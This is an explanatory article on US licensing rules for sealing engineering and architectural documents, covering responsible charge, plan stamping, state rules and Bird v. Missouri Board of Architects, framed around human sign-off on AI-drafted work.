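# Human sign-off on AI output and the rules for sealing engineering and architectural work

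## What a professional seal does and why it bears on AI approval

Engineers and architects in the United States need a license to practice. Each licensee has a seal, a personal stamp used with a signature to take responsibility for a drawing, calculation or report. Buildings, bridges and water systems are built from sealed documents, but the licensee who seals a document has seldom prepared all of it. Junior staff, drafters and outside consultants do much of that work, and AI software now does some of it. Licensing law therefore sets conditions on sealing work that others prepared, and state licensing authorities can suspend or revoke the license of anyone who seals work without meeting those conditions.

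A similar problem comes up wherever an organization lets AI produce something and wants a named person to approve it, or sign off, before anyone uses it. The seal is a useful case to study because it is a sign-off with detailed rules and penalties.

### What the seal is and which documents need it

The seal itself is a simple object. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the association of the US boards that license engineers and surveyors, drafts model texts for those boards. Under its *Model Rules* (2016), an engineer's seal must contain the state or territory, the engineer's name, the license number and the words "Professional Engineer", and it may be a rubber stamp. Architects in Rhode Island use a seal with two concentric circles, an inch and a half across, around the state emblem. The Rhode Island Board of Examination and Registration of Architects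 only lends the right to the stamp, and an architect who retires or loses registration must return it.

The signature turns the seal into a statement by a particular person. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), the companion text for legislatures, defines a signature as a mark that the licensee makes intending to verify or authenticate a document. A digital signature must be under the signer's sole control, and any change to the file must invalidate it.

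Under the model rules, licensees must seal, sign and date all final specifications, reports, drawings, plans and calculations that they present to a client or a public agency. Working drawings are exempt if they carry a notice in large bold letters that they are preliminary and not for construction. New York's statute, *Special provisions* (New York State Senate, 2017), forbids state and local officials who enforce building law from accepting plans that lack a licensed professional's seal. It exempts farm buildings, houses of 1,500 square feet or less, and alterations that cost $10,000 or less and do not affect structural or public safety.

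New York also requires an engineer who changes a sealed sheet to add a second seal, the words "altered by", a signature, the date and a description of the change. Anyone who reads the drawing years later can then see who is responsible for each part.

An engineer must be licensed to use a seal. Under the NCEES model law, a license usually requires an engineering degree, four years of progressive experience, two national examinations and five references. A licensed engineer may seal only work that is within his or her competence and that he or she prepared or had in responsible charge, which means direct control and personal supervision. The matching requirement for architects is usually called responsible control. People without a license may do much of the drafting and calculation, but the model law does not let them make final designs or decisions, and it requires a licensee to verify their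 work.

### Who makes the rules

States handle licensing through boards that their legislatures create by statute. In the NCEES model, the governor appoints the board's members, most of them from the licensed professions and some from the general public. The board can adopt rules that bind everyone it licenses, subpoena records, impose fines, and suspend or revoke a license. One of the listed grounds for discipline is sealing documents that the licensee neither prepared nor had in responsible charge. This ground does not require a defective design or harm to anyone.

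NCEES supplies drafts, and its member boards vote on changes to them at an annual meeting, but a draft has no force until a legislature or a board adopts it. Architects have a parallel body, the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB). NCARB's *Model Rules of Conduct* (2018) contains only mandatory rules and leaves out the aspirational ones that professional associations tend to include in their codes. The Iowa Architectural Examining Board's *Rules of conduct* (2025) shows what "mandatory" means in practice, since it makes failure to follow the rules itself grounds for discipline.

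A recent statement on AI shows the difference between a model text and a rule. NCEES adopted a position statement on the responsible use of AI in August 2025, according to its *Licensure Exchange* (2025). The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to every licensee in January 2026. The board's covering letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), recommended it as guidance but said that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. An Idaho engineer who ignored the statement that month broke no rule by doing so, although the state's ordinary sealing rules still applied to AI-drafted plans.

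The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is a membership society, and its Board of Ethical Review (BER) is not a licensing board. NSPE's *Ethics Reference Guide* (2021) describes the BER as seven licensed engineers, appointed by the society's president, who give opinions on how to interpret the society's own code of ethics. The index page, NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, warns that the opinions are not legal advice and that engineers should check the law for themselves. BER opinions are therefore advisory, unlike licensing board rules, which are binding. The opinions are still useful because they work through particular cases in more detail than a two-line rule can. The society's code also requires engineers to obey state licensing law, so a BER opinion can depend on that law too.

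### Two things a signature can do

*50-State Survey of Licensed Design Professional's Stamping and Sealing Obligations* (Ninneman, Garrison and colleagues, 2018) reproduces Alabama's licensing statute, under which an engineer who signs a sealed document certifies that he or she is competent in the subject and responsible for the work product. The Alabama board's rule adds that the seal signifies that the engineer prepared the document, had it in responsible charge, or reviewed another licensee's document in enough depth to assume responsibility for it.

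Certifying responsibility for work is different from certifying control over it. Signing makes the engineer responsible, and an engineer who has not read a page is as responsible for it as one who has checked every figure. Whether the engineer competently controlled or checked the work depends on what happened before signing, and the signature cannot change that.

An invented example shows how someone can take responsibility for a design without a competent check, and how a design can be checked without anyone taking responsibility for it. A drafting service sends an engineer named Ortega the roof truss drawings for a school gym. She has never worked with the service, and she seals the drawings without opening the calculations. She is responsible if the roof sags, but no competent person has checked the trusses. Suppose instead that Ortega is away, and a colleague named Lind, who has designed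 roofs for twenty years, spends two days reworking the snow load, finds a connection that is too weak and gets it fixed, but signs nothing. The trusses have now had a competent check, but the drawings name nobody who is responsible for them. A New York building official would have to reject Lind's drawings, even though they are safer, and could accept Ortega's, because on paper hers look the same as drawings that an engineer has properly checked.

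Licensing law relies on responsibility to get signers to check the work. Someone who will have to answer for a failed roof has a reason to check the calculations before signing. That works only if mistakes are discovered and traced to the signer, and a weak connection can go unnoticed until the first heavy snow. Even when the signer checks nothing, responsibility gives the owner of a failed building someone to claim against and the licensing board someone to investigate, but only after the failure.

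Official advice on AI tends to treat responsibility for sealed work and review of that work together. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) states in a single sentence that licensees are ultimately responsible for whatever they sign and seal and should review AI outputs for completeness and accuracy. But signing makes a licensee responsible whether or not the review takes place. In the hypothetical case behind NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an engineer cross-checked an AI-drafted report against journal articles but gave AI-generated plans only a cursory look, and was responsible for both.

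### A test for rubber stamping

Rubber stamping is approval that the approver would have given whatever the work contained. This definition suggests a counterfactual test: would the approver have refused the work if it had been wrong? Two awkward cases show how well the test works.

Two hypothetical reviewers each approved 200 sets of drawings last year and refused none. One recalculated the main loads on every set and compared the connections with the building code, but the designers were good and she found no problems. The other signed without opening the files. She would have refused a set with an undersized beam and he would have signed it, so only she passes the test. A 100 percent approval rate therefore does not prove rubber stamping. Someone could tell the two reviewers apart only by seeing what each does with a flawed set, perhaps by slipping one into the pile.

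A careless reviewer who sometimes refuses is a harder case. Suppose he sends back one set of drawings in ten, because a title block is incomplete or the workday is almost over. Read literally, the definition does not count him as a rubber stamp, since an incomplete title block is something in the drawings that would make him refuse. Yet he would pass an undersized beam as readily as a sound one. The test therefore has to name the kind of error at stake, so that he counts as a rubber stamp for structural safety even though he does review title blocks.

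He will refuse a few flawed sets at five o'clock by luck, so those refusals don't show that his approvals are informative. An approval carries information about an error only if he is more likely to refuse flawed work than sound work, that is, if P(refusal | error) > P(refusal | no error).

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 sets of drawings contain a serious structural error. A reviewer who catches four-fifths of the flawed sets and refuses no others approves 960 sets, of which 10, or about 1 percent, are flawed. A reviewer who refuses one set in ten at random approves 900, of which an average of 45, or 5 percent, are flawed. That is the same share as before the review, so the second reviewer's approval gives the client no information about whether a set is structurally sound.

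The catch rate is the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds, which is 80 percent for the better reviewer here. It makes the test a matter of degree. Many real reviewers would notice a missing column but overlook a wrong load factor. It would be rash to rely on them to check load factors, though calling them rubber stamps would be unfair.

A reviewer can pass this test and still break the licensing rules. Boards discipline professionals for plan stamping, which is sealing documents without having controlled their preparation or reviewed them as the rules require. In Rhode Island, an architect who corrects every mistake in drawings that others have finished generally still lacks the responsible control needed to seal them, because the state's Board of Examination and Registration of Architects requires control and detailed knowledge throughout the preparation.

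### What AI changes

The rules on sealing developed around human assistants. A junior engineer might need two weeks to produce a set of drawings that a senior colleague could review in a day or two, so the pace of drafting limited how much work arrived for a seal. The senior engineer could also ask the junior why a column stood where it did, and the junior had a job and a future license to lose. AI software can produce a draft in minutes, but an engineer still needs hours or days to check it properly. The software also holds no license and is not accountable to a licensing board.

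The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors has reported a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses. In architecture, NCARB's directors accept that the spread of AI raises legitimate questions about how an architect's responsibility and accountability might change, according to Building Enclosure in *NCARB's Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*.

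One response would be to hold someone on the producing side accountable. NSPE holds that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This is a professional society's policy and isn't binding. Even if it became law, it would add another responsible party, and someone would still have to check the trusses.

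Signing a document takes a few seconds whatever its length, but checking it takes longer with every sheet. As AI output outgrows the time people have for review, they can keep signing everything while checking less of it, and the signatures will look the same. The question is whether rules like those for sealing can ensure that someone competent checks the work before signing it. Engineering is a good field in which to study this because the signer has passed examinations and holds a license that a board can revoke. A manager who approves an AI-written safety report, or a programmer who approves AI-written code, usually has passed no such examinations and holds no such license.

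## What responsible charge requires during the work

The NCEES model law defines responsible charge in one line, as direct control and personal supervision. It does not specify how much control is enough, which parts of the work that control must cover, or when the engineer must exercise it.

The same law defines the seal as a symbol, image or list of information and doesn't mention control. NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) include a proposal to add that the seal represents that the professional is "in responsible control of the sealed document". "Responsible control" is the architects' term. The motion would only send this wording to a drafting committee. Member boards would have to vote again, in 2027 at the earliest, before the model law changed.

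Some states have added detail to the one-line definition. Under the Maryland Code's *Business Occupations and Professions § 14-101*, responsible charge covers only engineering that requires initiative, professional skill and independent judgment. The Alabama State Board of Registration for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Definitions* (2025) is more demanding, requiring the licensee to have made decisions on technical matters of policy and design and exercised professional judgment in every engineering matter that the plans embody. The licensee must also have enough control that the client can reasonably presume that the engineer it hired is the one providing the service.

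### Four conditions in the model rules

NCEES spells out the definition in its model rules. In the August 2022 edition, a document counts as prepared under a licensee's responsible charge only if the licensee meets four conditions and documents having met them:

1. The client asks the licensee, or someone in the licensee's firm, directly for the work.
2. The licensee supervises the preparation of the document and has input before it is complete.
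3. The licensee reviews the final document.
4. The licensee has the authority to make any necessary and appropriate changes to the final document, and makes them.

The conditions are the same for remote work as for work in the next room.

NCEES does not explain each condition, but it probably requires a direct request from the client to block a familiar kind of plan stamping, in which a drafting service sells finished plans and then looks for an engineer to seal them. A direct request also lets the engineer ask the client what the building is for. The engineer's input is probably required before the plans are complete because changes are easier to make early. A column that takes a minute to move on a sketch may take weeks to move once sixty sheets depend on it, and an engineer who first sees it at that stage will be under pressure to leave it where it is.

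The engineer must review the final version even after being involved from the start, because a drafter can transpose a digit in the last week. The engineer must also have the authority to change the design, since someone who can only comment on it does not control it. An engineer who has that authority but leaves a known error in place has not met the condition either. The engineer must document all this, which gives a licensing board something to examine later besides the engineer's word.

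An engineer who sees the drawings only when they are finished can satisfy the conditions on final review and changes, but not the condition requiring input before completion. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* (2017), a position statement revised in 2019, requires the engineer to be actively engaged "from conception to completion" and to make the engineering decisions personally or have supervisory direction and control over the people who do. It explicitly says that reviewing documents after they are prepared, without involvement in the design and development, does not count as responsible charge. The statement is advisory and had a sunset date of September 2022, but the model rules lead to the same result.

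Requiring supervision during the work may seem too strict, since a careful engineer who spends a week on finished drawings could find more errors than a distracted supervisor who attended every meeting. The late reviewer also sees the design fresh, and may notice a mistake the supervisor has overlooked since the first sketch. But finished drawings seldom show which options the designers rejected, or which soil reading they threw out because it looked wrong. A reviewer who doesn't know about the reading can't ask about it. I-beams and footings that look reasonable on paper may therefore rest on an assumption that only someone present at the time could have challenged. Both kinds of scrutiny are useful, and many firms do have a second engineer check a design. The rules on responsible charge concern only which of the two engineers may seal it, and some states let a licensee adopt unsupervised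 work after a full review.

Until May 2024, licensed engineers in North Carolina could exercise responsible charge only over their own employees, according to Tripp, in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*. The old rule required the licensee or an employee to handle client contacts, financial control and employee training, among other things. The new rule also covers subcontractors, but the licensee must have and use the authority to change or reject both work in progress and the final product. The licensee also bears the burden of demonstrating responsible charge and must keep the records to do so.

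Employment had been a poor proxy for control. Tripp points out that a licensee can no longer satisfy the requirement by hiring people and supervising them poorly. The board's counsel also recommends a ten-question self-test that Stacey Smith, a former board member, wrote for the board's newsletter in 2016. One question is whether the engineer spent enough time during the work to understand its details. Another is whether the engineer knows the capabilities and methods of the people doing it.

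### Florida's criteria

The NCEES conditions concern the preparation of documents, while Florida's rule defines responsible charge as the degree of control an engineer must maintain over engineering decisions, whether the engineer makes them or supervises the people who do. The engineer with that control is the engineer of record. The definition is in Rule 61G15-18.011 of the Florida Administrative Code, *Definitions*, which dates from 1980 and is described here as amended through June 2009.

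For responsible charge, only decisions that could endanger public health, safety or welfare matter. The rule's examples include choosing which engineering alternatives to investigate and comparing them; selecting design standards, methods and materials; deciding how to test materials or completed works; and developing operating and maintenance procedures. An engineer of record can therefore let a drafter lay out a title block, but not choose between steel and timber for a beam that supports the roof.

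The engineer must consider the alternatives and either make these decisions personally or review and approve proposed decisions before anyone carries them out. The engineer does not have to be present, but must be reachable by electronic means within a reasonable time.

"Before anyone carries it out" could mean before the decision goes into the drawings or before a contractor builds it. The second reading is hard to reconcile with other parts of the rule, which require the engineer to judge recommendations before they enter the work and to be able to review the design at any time while the project is developing. Under that reading, an engineer who first saw a complete set of plans the day before construction could still approve every decision in time.

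Judging a recommendation means deciding whether it is valid, whether it applies to the project and whether the person making it is qualified. Suppose a soil consultant tells the engineer of record that the ground under a clinic can bear 3,000 pounds per square foot. The engineer would want to know whether the test borings were under the clinic or across the road, whether the figure suits the type of foundation planned, and whether the consultant has worked with this kind of clay. The engineer does not have to repeat the borings. These checks are meant to keep a figure from entering the design merely because an expert supplied it.

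Florida applies similar reasoning to standard details, the ready-made drawings of common components that agencies and design manuals supply. A guardrail connection that works on most roads, for example, may not work on a particular bridge. Even when the state transportation department mandates a detail, the engineer of record must analyze it as far as sound professional judgment requires before approving its use.

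The engineer must also personally know the technical abilities of the people doing the work and be satisfied that those abilities are sufficient. This requirement probably does more for safety than its place near the end of the rule suggests. Supervisors cannot recheck everything, so they have to decide where to look. An engineer who knows that a designer is reliable on steel but new to timber can focus on checking the timber. A résumé or a firm's reputation gives much weaker guidance. The criterion refers to technical personnel, so a board that applies it to AI software has to decide what the equivalent would be.

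### An engineer who checked the drawings but made none of the decisions

NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings*, Case 20-2, which the BER decided in 2020, shows the difference between controlling a document and controlling the decisions in it. A public agency hires a consulting firm to prepare plans for rehabilitating underground utility lines. The agency's engineering staff study the condition of the lines and choose a repair method for each segment. The firm's licensed engineers then produce the drawings from those choices, using maps and as-built plans from the agency, and make whatever revisions the agency directs. The firm never receives the data on the condition of the lines.

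Engineer A, who works at the firm and is qualified to design such repairs, reviews the drawings before they go to the agency. When the agency is ready to seek bids, it asks the firm to seal them. Engineer A objects that the firm made no engineering decisions. The agency says that preparing and reviewing the drawings is enough.

The BER concluded that it would be unethical for Engineer A to seal the plans. The review had compared the drawings with the agency's instructions, and Engineer A could not check whether those instructions were right. If the agency had chosen to line a pipe that was about to collapse, a perfect drawing of the lining would still have passed the review. The BER thought it more appropriate for the agency's own engineers to seal the plans, since the agency had made the design decisions.

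Engineer A comes close to meeting a literal reading of the NCEES conditions. The client came directly to the firm, and Engineer A directed the preparation of the drawings and reviewed the final set. But Engineer A lacked real authority to change the repair methods and the data needed to use that authority sensibly. Engineer A falls short of Florida's criteria more clearly, because choosing a repair method for each segment means selecting among engineering alternatives, and Engineer A selected none of them.

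The agency could have obtained the seal by giving Engineer A the condition data and letting Engineer A reconsider each segment. Its staff's choices would then have been recommendations for Engineer A to judge. Even if Engineer A had accepted them all and the drawings had come out identical, a licensed engineer would have had the chance to find a bad choice and the freedom to change it.

The case also shows why a board cannot infer responsible charge from competence and effort. Engineer A was qualified and did check the drawings. The NSPE opinion warns that agencies that keep the decisions and buy only the drawings turn engineering services into a commodity or, worse, encourage plan stamping. That complaint is partly about the profession's commercial interests, but the safety argument doesn't depend on them, because a contractor who sees Engineer A's seal would reasonably believe that Engineer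 A had judged the repairs.

### Drafting, management rank and liability

Drafting alone does not require an engineer, and it is not enough to justify a seal. According to the Construction Specifications Institute (CSI, 2024), services limited to computer-aided drafting or building information modeling (the construction of a digital model of a building) commonly fall outside the legal definition of engineering practice, so they need no licensed engineer in charge. The boundary can be hard to see in practice. For example, a drafter might move a pipe two feet on the screen to avoid a duct. If the pipe carries rainwater across an empty ceiling, the drafter has only tidied the drawing, but if it now passes through a beam, the drafter may have made an engineering decision.

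Under the Florida Administrative Code, an engineer's management control over other engineers does not count as responsible charge unless that engineer also exercises independent engineering judgment. Running a department's budget and personnel has no bearing on whether an engineer is in responsible charge. A department head who only handles administration for a group of bridge designers is not in responsible charge of their bridges, though a licensed engineer three levels down may be.

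In Case 86-02, which the 2020 NSPE opinion describes, the chief engineer of a large firm had no time to review plans in detail but sealed them because he trusted the people he had hired. The BER thought that trust in good staff did not replace the chief engineer's own involvement. He should help establish the design concept and requirements, review elements of the design as it develops and be available for technical questions. Many engineers protested that the opinion did not match ordinary practice. The BER later softened its position on how detailed the checking must be, but still expected the engineer to direct and control the work carefully.

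Accepting liability is not enough to put an engineer in responsible charge in Florida or Alabama. Florida's rule excludes financial liability from the meaning of the term, so having to pay for a collapsed roof does not put a firm's owner in responsible charge of the roof's design. The Alabama State Board of Registration for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors includes "legal responsibility" in its definition, but also requires direct control and personal supervision.

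### The question test

A board investigating a sealed drawing usually did not see whether the engineer supervised the work. Florida and California therefore test whether the engineer can answer detailed questions about the engineering decisions. California's version, section 404.1 of the California Code of Regulations (*Responsible Charge*), dates from 1977. Both states give similar examples of topics, such as design criteria, methods of analysis, the choice of materials, the economics of other solutions, and environmental considerations. The engineer has to explain the decisions but does not have to defend them as if under cross-examination, so someone who chose concrete when a colleague would have chosen steel can pass by explaining why.

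The two versions differ in ways that matter.

| | Florida Administrative Code | California Code of Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Who puts the questions | No particular person | People whom the board has licensed in the relevant branch and who are proficient in the field |
| What the answers must leave little doubt about | Proficiency for the work, and involvement in it | Technical knowledge of the engineering |
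| What the engineer must show about the decisions | Having made them | Having made them, or having reviewed and approved them |

Florida's requirement that the engineer "made" the decisions is not absolute, because the same rule also allows an engineer to approve decisions that others propose. The rule's reference to involvement is the more important difference. California's choice of questioner is also sensible, because a general manager would struggle to tell a good answer about soil pressure from one that is merely fluent.

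An engineer could pass a board's questioning by studying the finished work. Suppose an engineer named Varga receives complete plans and calculations for a footbridge he had no part in designing, and studies them for two weeks before sealing them. A board member later asks which code governs the crowd load and how the designers analyzed vibration. Varga answers both questions well because the answers are in the calculations. Asked why the bridge is steel and not timber, he gives a sound reason about span and maintenance. The designers actually chose steel because a local fabricator had some to spare, but the board member has no way of knowing that.

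Varga would find it harder to answer questions about the project's history, such as which other layouts he considered, why he dropped them, and what he changed after the first site visit. Under Florida's rule, engineers are expected to define the span and degree of their control and explain how they exercised it. To answer honestly, Varga would have to admit that he exercised none until the design was finished. In California he could truthfully say that he reviewed and approved every decision, which is closer to what that state's test requires. But he would still have to explain the extent of his control, and the rest of section 404.1 requires an engineer to exercise independent control and direction over the work. If he lied, he might get through in either state unless someone compared his answers with emails, dated markups or the designers' recollections.

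Answers to the technical questions can show that a signer understands a design, but they are weak evidence that he controlled it. The questions are most useful for catching a signer who never opened the file. Ortega, the engineer in the earlier example who sealed a gym's roof trusses without looking at the calculations, could not say what snow load the designers had assumed, and he would find it difficult to bluff an engineer who designs roofs.

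Passing the test, as Varga did, does not fully prove responsible charge, and Florida lists the test with other considerations, such as the ability to review the design throughout the project. Passing is much better evidence that a competent person has studied the work. Two weeks of study may well have taught Varga more than some supervisors know about the designs they seal. The test is therefore useful to anyone mainly concerned about people approving work they haven't read.

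An engineer who understands a design can still miss its errors. Varga could explain clearly how the load travels from the deck to the foundations and never notice that the designers used the wind speed for a different county. An engineer who did everything properly can also fail the test after supervising forty more projects and forgetting the details of this one. Records help in that case, which is a good reason for North Carolina's rule that licensees must keep them. The Florida and California rules also don't require anyone to ask the questions before the engineer signs. Until a board or someone else asks them, the test affects the work only if the engineer expects that someone might.

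### How the architects' definition changed

An older version of NCARB's rules of conduct, which Wyoming appended to its own rules, explicitly settled Varga's case for architects. It defined responsible control as control over the content of technical submissions, and detailed professional knowledge of it, "during their preparation". Technical submissions are the drawings, specifications and similar documents that an architect issues. Architects had to exercise as much control and knowledge as they ordinarily do when they meet the professional standard of care.

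The Iowa Architectural Examining Board, which uses the term responsible charge for architects too, and the Delaware Administrative Code have used the same formula. Like Rhode Island, both rule out later review and correction. A diligent reviewer can acquire much of the detailed knowledge afterwards, but not control over decisions that have already been made.

Iowa allows an architect to incorporate information from manufacturers, consultants and other reasonably trusted sources, provided the architect has coordinated and reviewed it. Without an allowance like this, an architect could not seal the drawings for a building that includes a purchased elevator.

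NCARB's model law has since changed this wording. Member boards approved the change in June 2022 by 53 votes to 1, as described in NCARB's *Resolutions to be Acted Upon* (2023). The definition they replaced, then called responsible charge, already lacked the sentence on later review, but it still required control over the project's development and execution and detailed professional knowledge of both. The current definition, now called responsible control, requires the architect to be responsible for "exercising the ultimate authority over" the project's design and technical decisions, and to have "the knowledge and ability to oversee, delegate, and integrate" them. All this must conform to the standard of care.

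The new text fits the way large buildings are designed. One architect may coordinate a dozen consultants on a hospital, and no one could honestly certify detailed knowledge of everything they produce. NCARB's directors defended the change as giving flexibility to a profession whose practice keeps evolving. But the new wording is looser in two respects. It drops the word "detailed," and it requires the knowledge and *ability* to oversee decisions, where the earlier text required the control that architects ordinarily exercise. Under a literal reading, an architect with final authority who was able to oversee the work but hardly did so might satisfy the definition. A board would then have to rely on the standard of care to show that actual oversight was necessary.

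Mississippi's architecture board raised a related objection within a year. It considered "oversee", "delegate" and "integrate" ambiguous, and feared that this would hinder enforcement and leave architects unsure whether they were complying. It proposed adding an optional footnote to the model regulation on seals instead of changing the definition. States that adopted the footnote would require the architect to have contact with the client, be involved before the documents were complete, and review the final version. "Mere review" of work prepared by people the architect did not employ would not count. Mississippi took these criteria from rules in use in several states and from the NCEES model rules.

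NCARB's directors opposed the proposal 14 to 0. They argued that it would reduce flexibility and encourage states to diverge, when a model law is meant to bring them together. Their lawyers also found that the footnote would have narrowed the meaning of "responsible control" only for sealing, and not for the rule that lets unlicensed people do architectural work under an architect's responsible control. An unlicensed designer could then have worked lawfully under an architect and still produced drawings that the architect was not allowed to seal.

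The gap is a drafting problem that a better-placed amendment could fix. The lawyers suggested attaching the footnote to the definition if NCARB chose not to oppose it. Uniformity is a fair goal, but it gives little reason to choose one uniform rule over another. Mississippi's point about enforcement is harder to dismiss. A board can use dated files to establish whether an architect commented on a school's floor plans before they were complete, but it would be much harder to show that an architect with a license, a good education and final say over the project lacked the ability to oversee it.

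## When review can replace supervision, and how thorough it must be

Licensees sometimes receive plans after the design work is finished. The original engineer may have died, retired or fallen out with the client, or a restaurant chain may want to build in one state what it has already built in another. If the law always required supervision from the start, the new engineer would have to redesign the building even if the existing plans were sound. Several states therefore let a professional adopt such work, which means sealing it after a full review without having supervised it.

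### Rules for adopting finished work

The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *General provisions for design professions*, as they stood in September 2024, make it unprofessional conduct for a licensee to seal documents without having performed or thoroughly reviewed the professional services behind them. If neither the licensee nor a directly supervised employee prepared the documents, the licensee must also write a thorough evaluation of the work, sign and seal that evaluation, and keep it for at least six years. The evaluation must cover the drawings, specifications, calculations and code references, and identify the project, the date, the source of the documents and the client it was written for.

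The New York State Education Department's *Guidelines for Professional Engineering Practice in New York State* explain the rule but lack its legal force. Their examples of work that an engineer might adopt include mail-order house plans, a franchise's standard restaurant, prefabricated structures, and drawings that an owner or an owner's unlicensed employee made for the owner's own building. The engineer has to adapt mail-order and franchise plans to the site. For example, a cabin designed for mild winters may have rafters too light for snow in the Adirondacks, so the engineer would have to recheck the roof and correct it. An engineer who seals the result may be as fully responsible for it as if he or she had prepared every document.

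The guidelines treat unlicensed design businesses differently. An engineer who learns that an unauthorized firm has provided engineering services to a New York client should report the firm to the department. So a homeowner's own drawings can qualify for adoption, while equally good drawings from a drafting company lead to an investigation. This is probably because a business that could always find an engineer to adopt its plans would have little need to employ one.

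The written evaluation makes the rule easier to enforce. It is hard to prove years later that a review was shallow, but in New York a missing evaluation is itself misconduct. The evaluation must also list the codes and standards used to check the calculations, so the engineer has to either open the calculations or invent the list. But the evaluation stays in the engineer's own files, and the rule does not require anyone else to read it. The rule also does not define "thorough" in hours, sheets or calculations redone. An engineer could reuse one evaluation vague enough to fit any house, and nobody would notice without comparing several of that engineer's evaluations.

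Utah's statute, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, lets an engineer seal plans by another engineer or architect licensed in any state, or by someone the law exempts from licensing. The engineer must thoroughly review the plans against the law and professional standards, and make any necessary corrections before the plans go to a building official or client as final. This section of the statute does not require a written evaluation, so an investigator in Utah may have less to examine.

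Under the California Code of Regulations, a "successor licensee" is an engineer who takes over because the original engineer is unavailable or because the project adapts an earlier design to a new site. The successor must have the same control over engineering decisions as any other engineer in responsible charge, and must be able to answer the same detailed questions about those decisions. The original engineer remains responsible for his or her own services.

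Missouri adopted a more demanding successor rule in 2003. It required the successor to perform all the professional services, including building a complete design file with design criteria, calculations and code research. Only work such as drafting did not have to be redone, and the successor had the burden of proving compliance.

A Missouri successor in effect redoes the engineering and keeps the drawings. For a single roof beam, the successor would work out the load and then compare the answer with the plans. A reviewer in Utah might instead read the original calculation line by line. A fresh calculation is probably better at exposing a wrong assumption, because someone who follows another person's steps can easily accept the starting point too. But it takes longer, and saving time is a large part of the reason for adopting someone else's work.

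Architects have a similar route. NCARB's model law allows for prototype building documents, which a company uses to construct nearly the same building in many places.

Some states are less willing to accept work by unlicensed designers. The Mississippi Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Surveyors' *Building Official's Guide to Engineering Requirements* says that when an unlicensed person has designed a project that needs sealed documents, the building official should direct the owner to hire a registered professional. That professional must have the construction documents prepared under his or her own control and supervision. The guide warns that such projects may be prone to plan stamping. In Mississippi, an owner's drawings that a New York engineer could review, correct and seal would probably serve only to show the professional what the owner wants.

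### Bird v. Missouri Board of Architects

Bruce Bird, an engineer, adopted an architect's plans before Missouri had its successor rule, and his licensing board tried to suspend him for it. The dispute ended with the Supreme Court of Missouri's decision in *Bird v. Missouri Board of Architects* (2008).

In April 2001 a builder called Landmark hired an architect, Allen McInnis, to design a warehouse and office in Independence. The city's planning commission rejected the first plans. McInnis revised them, billed Landmark another $17,000, and would not sign or seal anything until Landmark paid. Landmark refused and hired Bird's firm to complete the plans, get the city's final approval and serve as engineer of record.

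Bird had no connection with McInnis and had never supervised him. Bird made structural calculations, computed storm water runoff, revised the roof structure and moved a doorway. He then sealed every page, although much of the work was originally McInnis's. McInnis complained to the licensing board, told the city that he had not authorized the use of his drawings, and reported them to the police as stolen. Bird asked the city for permission to withdraw the plans.

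The board argued that Bird had not supervised the preparation of the plans. Nobody claimed that they were substandard. The licensing statute required engineers to seal final documents prepared by them or under their "immediate personal supervision", and a board regulation prohibited sealing any others. Another regulation, much like the NCEES model rules, defined such supervision as covering each step of the preparation, with input before completion. The state's Administrative Hearing Commission agreed that Bird was subject to discipline, and the board suspended his license for three years, to be followed by a year of probation. A circuit court stayed the order while Bird challenged it. In June 2008, all seven participating judges of the state's Supreme Court ruled in his favor.

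The court read the word "prepared" broadly. It reasoned that an engineer can prepare plans for submission without drafting every piece from scratch, since otherwise an engineer could not copy a detail from a standard text or reuse an old drawing. Bird had reviewed all the documents, and nothing in the record suggested that he had failed to check and recalculate them as appropriate, so the court concluded that he had prepared them.

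The court then limited the supervision requirement to unlicensed subordinates such as drafters, whose work a licensee must supervise to ensure its safety and quality. The board could not require Bird to supervise McInnis, because McInnis was also a licensee. AI software has no license, so this part of the ruling does not obviously help an engineer who seals its output. Bird also did not have to mark which parts were his. Missouri let licensees use a disclaimer to divide responsibility, and by leaving it out he took responsibility for the whole project.

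The judges also objected to the board's motives. At the disciplinary hearing, the state's lawyer had urged a substantial penalty because the affair had "ruined" the architect's career. The court answered that professional regulation exists to protect the public and any financial protection for licensees is a side effect. It suspected that the complaint was really part of the architect's fee dispute.

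Bird won partly because the commission had acknowledged that he thoroughly reviewed McInnis's work as well as his own changes. The court therefore did not have to decide what should happen to an engineer who adopts a colleague's plans after a quick look. It said the statute "only allocates personal responsibility", which suggests that an engineer could comply just by accepting the blame for whatever went wrong. But it also treated Bird as having prepared the plans because he had reviewed them, and it contrasted him with the engineers in the Hyatt Regency walkway collapse, who had failed to review drawings for which they were responsible. Reading the statute to require review fits better with protecting the public, who gain little when an engineer accepts the blame for plans that nobody checked.

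Whether the author is licensed is also only a rough guide to which plans need supervision. McInnis had a license, but he never sealed these drawings, so he had not certified that they were finished or correct. An experienced unlicensed drafter's completed work might well have been more reliable. A license shows that its holder once met certain standards, but a reviewer still has to check whether this particular roof is strong enough.

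The ruling interprets Missouri's statute and does not bind other states. Hawaii also makes it misconduct to seal a document that the licensee neither prepared nor supervised, according to the Hawaii Board of Professional Engineers, Architects, Surveyors, and Landscape Architects' *Notice Regarding "Plan Stamping" & Consumer Resources* (2025). An engineer in Hawaii in Bird's position would have to persuade the board or a court that careful review counts as preparation there too.

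NSPE's ethics panel, the BER, has been stricter than the Missouri court. NSPE's *Equipment Design Certification* (Case 20-6) recounts an earlier case about an alarm and public address system. An engineer designed an interface to connect the system to existing speakers, but also sealed the manufacturer's plans. The BER found that the engineer had no control over the manufacturer's design, and advised sealing only the interface drawings and asking the manufacturer to find another engineer to seal the rest. The engineer knew less about the manufacturer's design than Bird knew about the warehouse, but the BER objected to the lack of control, not the quality of the review.

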